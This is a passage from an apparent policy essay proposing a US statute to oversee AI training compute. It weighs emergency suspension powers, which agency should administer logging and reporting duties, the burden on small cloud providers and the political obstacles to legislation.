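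The Wiretap Act also offers a model for emergencies. In some urgent cases officials may start an interception without a court order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours. A compute statute could allow a suspension on the same terms. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 20,000 chips idle for 48 hours would cost $1.92 million. The statute should specify who pays if the judge refuses the order. It would also need to protect a provider from being sued by its customer for complying.

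### Who should administer it

The FCC knows the most about capability duties, because it has administered CALEA for three decades. But its expertise is in communications networks, so it would have to learn about AI chips and training from scratch. Having several commissioners also does not guarantee stability, since two of them were enough to withdraw the network-security ruling in November 2025.

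BIS knows more about the technology and the industry. It wrote the rules on advanced chips, drafted the cloud proposal and already handles confidential business information. But it normally deals with foreign trade, and American companies may resent an export control agency supervising them at home. BIS also makes export rules largely outside ordinary rulemaking procedure. Congress should not extend that freedom to a domestic program, because public comment and court review would help the rules last.

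Romney's bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The bill authorized $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Such an office could focus entirely on compute oversight, but it would start without experience or established relationships with providers. The authorization would only permit spending, so a later Congress could provide much less than $50 million.

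The Energy Department, designated in the Hawley bill, has national laboratories well suited to classified testing but has less experience regulating commercial cloud services.

BIS is probably the best agency to administer the identification, logging and reporting duties, provided that Congress gives it a separate budget and staff for them. A different body should have the power to seek a suspension, so that the agency that sets the technical rules does not also decide which training runs to stop. CALEA divides authority in a similar way by leaving wiretap orders to judges.

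### The case against legislating

The most common objection is that Congress would write today's technical assumptions into law too early. Newsom warned about this in 2024, when he called AI a technology "still in its infancy". Flexible thresholds and duties stated as results would address much of this problem. But a statute built around large training runs would still miss dangerous models that developers train with little computing power or across many small sites, and adjusting the 10^26 threshold would not fix that. Congress could require a review every few years, or begin by gathering evidence, as the Hawley bill does. Waiting also has a drawback, because a shutdown capability that takes years to build won't be ready in time if work starts only when someone needs it.

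Critics also worry about smaller providers, which would have to spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers. SB 1047's cluster threshold would have exempted most of them but, like the one in Executive Order 14110, would have missed long training runs on smaller clusters. As chips improve, it also takes fewer of them to reach the threshold (about 44,000 B200s, compared with 100,000 H100s). A rule based on the size of the customer's rental would be fairer, because a small provider would have duties only if it accepted a very large rental.

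Congress could reduce the cost further by requiring chipmakers to supply monitoring tools at a reasonable charge, as CALEA requires of telephone equipment makers. Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies suggests that one supplier can provide such tools to many operators. But if every provider relied on Nvidia's software, one flaw could expose them all.

Losing business to foreign clouds is a more serious concern for a broad American mandate than for export controls. A customer that dislikes logging could rent in Europe or the Gulf instead. For now, BIS could often require logging there too through conditions on chip export licenses, but that power would weaken if other countries produced competitive chips. A short log of chips and hours would drive away few customers, while requiring providers to inspect code might drive away many. Congress would do well to start with duties that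 allied governments are willing to match.

Political opposition may be the largest obstacle to new legislation. In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and a President who signed such an act reluctantly could decline to enforce it. But the administration has been willing to regulate computing power when the target is China, as the November export rule shows.

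Positions on chips have also shifted quickly. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied with White House support in 2025 to keep an earlier chip bill out of the defense bill, but a year later congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills. Under this administration, a duty limited to foreign customers has a realistic chance of becoming law, while one that also covers Americans probably has very little.
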